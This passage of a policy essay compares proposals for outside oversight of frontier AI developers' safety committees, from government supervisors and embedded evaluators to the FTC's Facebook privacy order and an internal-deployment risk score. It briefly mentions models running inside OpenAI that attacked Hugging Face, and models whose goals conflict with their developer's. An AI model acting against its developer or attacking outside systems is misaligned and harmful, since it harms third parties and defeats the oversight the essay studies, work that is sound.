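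Advice without a threat behind it is almost untested. Companies in the 33/50 programme knew that the agency could inspect them, hospital trusts on the watch list knew what the next step would be, and North Carolina's schools faced a sanction as soon as they missed the target once. None of these studies covers advice without a threat, so they do not support the claim that such advice fails.

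## Proposals for supervising AI developers' safety bodies

Several proposals would involve outsiders more closely in an AI developer's safety decisions than current laws do. Some would let government supervisors attend meetings and delay launches. Others would strengthen the developer's own committee or let outside evaluators work inside the company. By early December 2026, only the evaluators had begun work, at Anthropic and OpenAI. They could publish some of their findings but could not stop a release. No regulator has designed a safety committee for an AI developer, but the US Federal Trade Commission designed a privacy committee for Facebook, with disputed results.

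### Supervisors who can attend meetings and delay launches

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, argues that governments should supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. A legislature would first prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees at any level and observe meetings. They could give informal guidance, require changes, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

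A supervisor with these powers would have seen that the safety report arrived at eleven the night before the Thursday meeting, and could have delayed Monday's launch until the members had read it. The EU's AI Office would probably have learned about the meeting only after the launch.

Wills wants supervisors to have discretion because nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write. Supervisors could begin by spreading good practice between developers, and use stronger powers only if they found a serious risk. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with the loss of a licence at the top.

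A government could misuse the same discretion, for example by delaying a model because its developer had criticised the president and calling this a safety decision. Wills acknowledges that supervisors could act arbitrarily, but does not propose a maximum delay or an appeals procedure. A law could require written reasons, a short time limit and a quick hearing before a judge, though a developer that needs the supervisor's goodwill for its next launch may not want to appeal.

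### Teams of examiners on the Federal Reserve's model

Some supporters of supervision would give each developer its own permanent team of examiners. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. They read frequent reports, met everyone from directors to specialists, and sometimes investigated a subject in depth. They left risk management to the bank and mainly judged how well it was done. An AI examiner could similarly ask committee members how they had concluded that a model was safe, and repeat the tests only if the answers were worrying.

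The cost would be manageable because there are so few frontier developers. Assigning a team of 20 to each of six companies would take 120 people. They would not all have to work in the companies' offices, since British bank supervisors generally work elsewhere. Continuing supervision between releases matters more, because a developer may already be using a dangerous model internally.

Examiners who see the same managers every week may start to think like them, or hope to work for them. Wills considers this kind of capture a particular risk when companies pay much more than the government, as AI developers do. Such capture has happened in banking. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and described examiners who deferred to banks and were reluctant to speak up.

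Moving examiners to a different company every few years would help, but it would lose the knowledge that justified a permanent team. It may be better for the team to collect the facts and for officials elsewhere to decide whether to escalate. Those officials would have fewer personal ties to the company, though they would still depend on the team's account. They would also need to be willing to act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about its mismanagement but moved too slowly.

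Examiners may also lack expertise, and part of this problem has no solution yet because AI lacks the widely accepted measures of risk that banking has. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to use tests to learn much about how a model will behave in other settings. Even a well-paid expert would have this difficulty, which is another reason for supervisors to prefer procedural advice.

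### Committees required by company law

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. Regulators would then have a committee to write to at every such company, and managers could not simply abolish it. But the requirement alone would not ensure that committee members read the reports they approve.

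Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, is more concerned with the staff who advise the board. When he wrote, OpenAI's leadership appointed its Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass warnings about a model to the board. The members rotated every year and had no protection against removal. The board therefore got its information from people the chief executive had chosen.

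Caputo bases his proposal on the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and are hard for a president to dismiss. He suggests that an AI company's board should ratify appointments to its safety teams, that members should be protected from removal, and that their funding should not depend on the company's growth. These changes would make it safer for an employee to object to a launch. They would not give a regulator any new power, and Caputo thinks external regulation would still be necessary.

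Formal powers can also fail if most employees side with the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Three days later, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned, according to Fan and Nguyen. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

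A regulator's threats might also drive members away, since a part-time expert might resign rather than risk public dismissal over a model that somebody else built. If three of the five members in the earlier example resigned, the company would have an excuse to change its rules and launch without them. A law could block the launch until the company filled the empty seats. It could also reserve personal penalties for members who hid information or refused to do the work, so that careful members had less reason to leave.

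Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor of corporate law, concluded from Altman's return that corporate governance cannot be a long-term substitute for government regulation of catastrophic risks, Board Agenda reported in 2023. He argued that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a cautious board to "pull the plug". He also thought that making directors independent of investors would not be enough, because they would still need incentives to pursue the public interest, perhaps including outside scrutiny of their decisions.

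Tallarita is probably right about companies that govern themselves, but his argument is weaker against a committee that works alongside a regulator. The committee may notice a problem months before the regulator would, and the regulator can stop a launch that the committee has no power to stop.

### Facebook's privacy committee

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, announced a settlement with Facebook. The FTC had accused the company of breaking a 2012 privacy order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and set up an independent privacy committee of its board. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020.

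The order included these protections:

- An independent nominating committee would choose the members. Removing one would take a supermajority, so Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled most of the shareholder votes, could not do it alone.
- Compliance officers would run the privacy programme, and only the privacy committee could remove them.
- An outside assessor would report to the committee every quarter. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor, who had to gather evidence independently and could not rely mainly on assurances from managers.
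- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers would each have to certify to the FTC that the company was complying.

The FTC's order goes further than Caputo's proposal because the company cannot withdraw the protections when they become inconvenient. The order governed procedure, and the FTC did not choose the committee's members or take a seat on it. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did little to change the business model and financial incentives behind the violations.

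In May 2023 the FTC claimed that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that put the public at substantial risk. It proposed to forbid the company, by then called Meta, from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied with the order. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in court.

If the FTC's allegations, which Meta disputes, are right, the assessor found problems that the committee had not got managers to fix. But any privacy programme on that scale will have some gaps, and without the committee's minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether its members challenged managers about them or just received the reports. The FTC proposed that the assessor, rather than the committee, decide when launches could resume, which suggests it had limited confidence in the committee.

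In 2023 and 2024, judges declined to halt the FTC's proceeding. It remains unconfirmed whether the FTC will impose the changes. The existing order is due to last until 2040.

A settlement could require an AI developer to have a similar committee. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes, and California is suing OpenAI. Either could ask for a protected committee and an assessor in return for dropping its claims, but would first need a strong enough case that the company had broken the law.

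### Oversight of models used inside the company

A committee that reviews only public launches can miss dangerous uses of a model inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers create an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, supported by an Internal Deployment Team. These bodies would supervise decisions to use advanced models internally and enforce rules on who could use them and how. Developers would also share safety information with selected government agencies before internal use began.

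The models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so this kind of board could have been responsible for them even if OpenAI's own committee was not. However, Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, which could adopt them without giving a regulator any power over the board.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would make safeguards on internal models tighten automatically, like the capital requirements on banks. One of the proposed measures estimates how much damage a model could do if its goals conflicted with its developer's:

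risk score = C × A × R

where C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models. If C is 100, A is 0.8 and R is 0.1, the score is 8. If the developer then connected the model to more systems and raised R to 0.5, the score would rise to 40. The developer might have to isolate the model, restrict its tools or arrange more independent tests.

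Automatic triggers give a captured examiner or a politician with a grudge less influence over whether regulators intervene. But the developer would supply much of the information behind the scores and have a reason to understate them. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, because the two American agencies that would run the system have no mandate to demand incident reports or enforce the safeguards.

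### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them with bank supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others followed. The comparison is only partly accurate, because bank supervisors, unlike these evaluators, have the power to make a company correct the problems they find.

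The case for such access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic had first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators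 argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report offer some early evidence about independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to trust the company not to use its veto.

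METR's evaluators received extensive additional information for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. In the review, they agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low. But they disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which they thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

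Anthropic's directors and trustees therefore have a second opinion from outside the company's management. The announced terms cover access and publication, but do not appear to require the board to answer METR's findings. Anthropic could require the board to respond without giving METR a veto. For example, the board could have to publish its reasons within 30 days whenever METR thought the company had misjudged a threshold.

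Six people may not be enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Federal Reserve's team for each large bank was about three times as big, and its examiners did not have to invent the tests they used.

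### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its first four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's, as the table shows. The table draws on Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) for METR; Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) for Apollo; and mainly Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for Transluce.

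| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for categories such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| Talking to employees | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance |
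| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say | No results about models used only inside the company |

Transluce acknowledges that its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

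Restricting conversations with employees could do the most damage. The Facebook order bars the assessor from relying mainly on managers' assurances, whereas Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove the point another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the firings give other employees a reason to be careful around evaluators.

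The pilot gives OpenAI's SSC a useful new role. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the SSC, which will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. These findings will give the committee information that managers did not write, which is especially valuable if the committee has no staff of its own.

This arrangement could also hide a failure by the committee. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model used only inside OpenAI, it could tell the SSC but not the public. Outsiders would not know that the SSC had been warned or whether it had acted. California's attorney general could ask for the full findings and the committee's response, since OpenAI agreed in the MOU to provide timely information.

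Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators' findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". A law might give the findings more weight. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. This was an early outline, and in early December evaluators still worked under voluntary agreements with developers.

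### Who could start an intervention and what would end it

The table compares the proposals by how an intervention would begin and end. Company law and Caputo's protections share a row because both leave most decisions to the board.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who could escalate | What would end it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision (Wills) | Supervisors find a serious risk | The agency, up to revoking a licence | The agency's decision | Time limits and appeals |
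| Continuous supervision | A worrying answer or report | The examiners' agency | The agency accepts that the company has fixed the problem | An agreed measure of whether a model is safe |
| Stronger committees (Fan and Nguyen; Caputo) | A missing committee, or a warning from safety staff | A court if the company breaks the law; otherwise the board | The company complies, or the board decides | A regulator's role in individual decisions |
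| Internal deployment board (Stix and colleagues) | A plan to use an advanced model internally | The company's own board | The board's decision | A way for outsiders to overrule the company |
| Automatic safeguards (Mehta) | A risk score rises or a test crosses a threshold | A government coordinator | The score falls | An agency with power to enforce them |
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | A finding or an incident | The developer's leaders or board; evaluators can publish | The developer's decision, or the end of the agreement | A duty to respond |

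Under most of these proposals, whoever starts an intervention also decides when it ends. This is convenient when the danger is hard to define in advance, but it would let a supervisor prolong a delay for political reasons or a board close an embarrassing inquiry early. An automatic end date would help with prolonged delays but not with inquiries closed early. For those, it would be better to require the evaluator who raised the concern to state publicly whether the company had resolved it.

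Advice from outsiders can also blur responsibility. Suppose a supervisor recommends releasing a model to 1,000 customers first, the committee agrees, and one of those customers uses it in a cyberattack. The committee could blame the supervisor, who could reply that the members were free to decline. The committee would normally be legally responsible, because the supervisor only gave advice. But if the members had good reason to expect a takeover if they refused, it would be unfair to hold them solely responsible.

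Written recommendations and recorded reasons would help establish who was to blame, but a supervisor's silence is harder to interpret. A supervisor who attends a meeting and raises no objection may have had no more time to read the report than the members did, yet the company could later claim that the supervisor's presence meant the government approved. A law that lets supervisors attend meetings should therefore state that their attendance does not count as approval.
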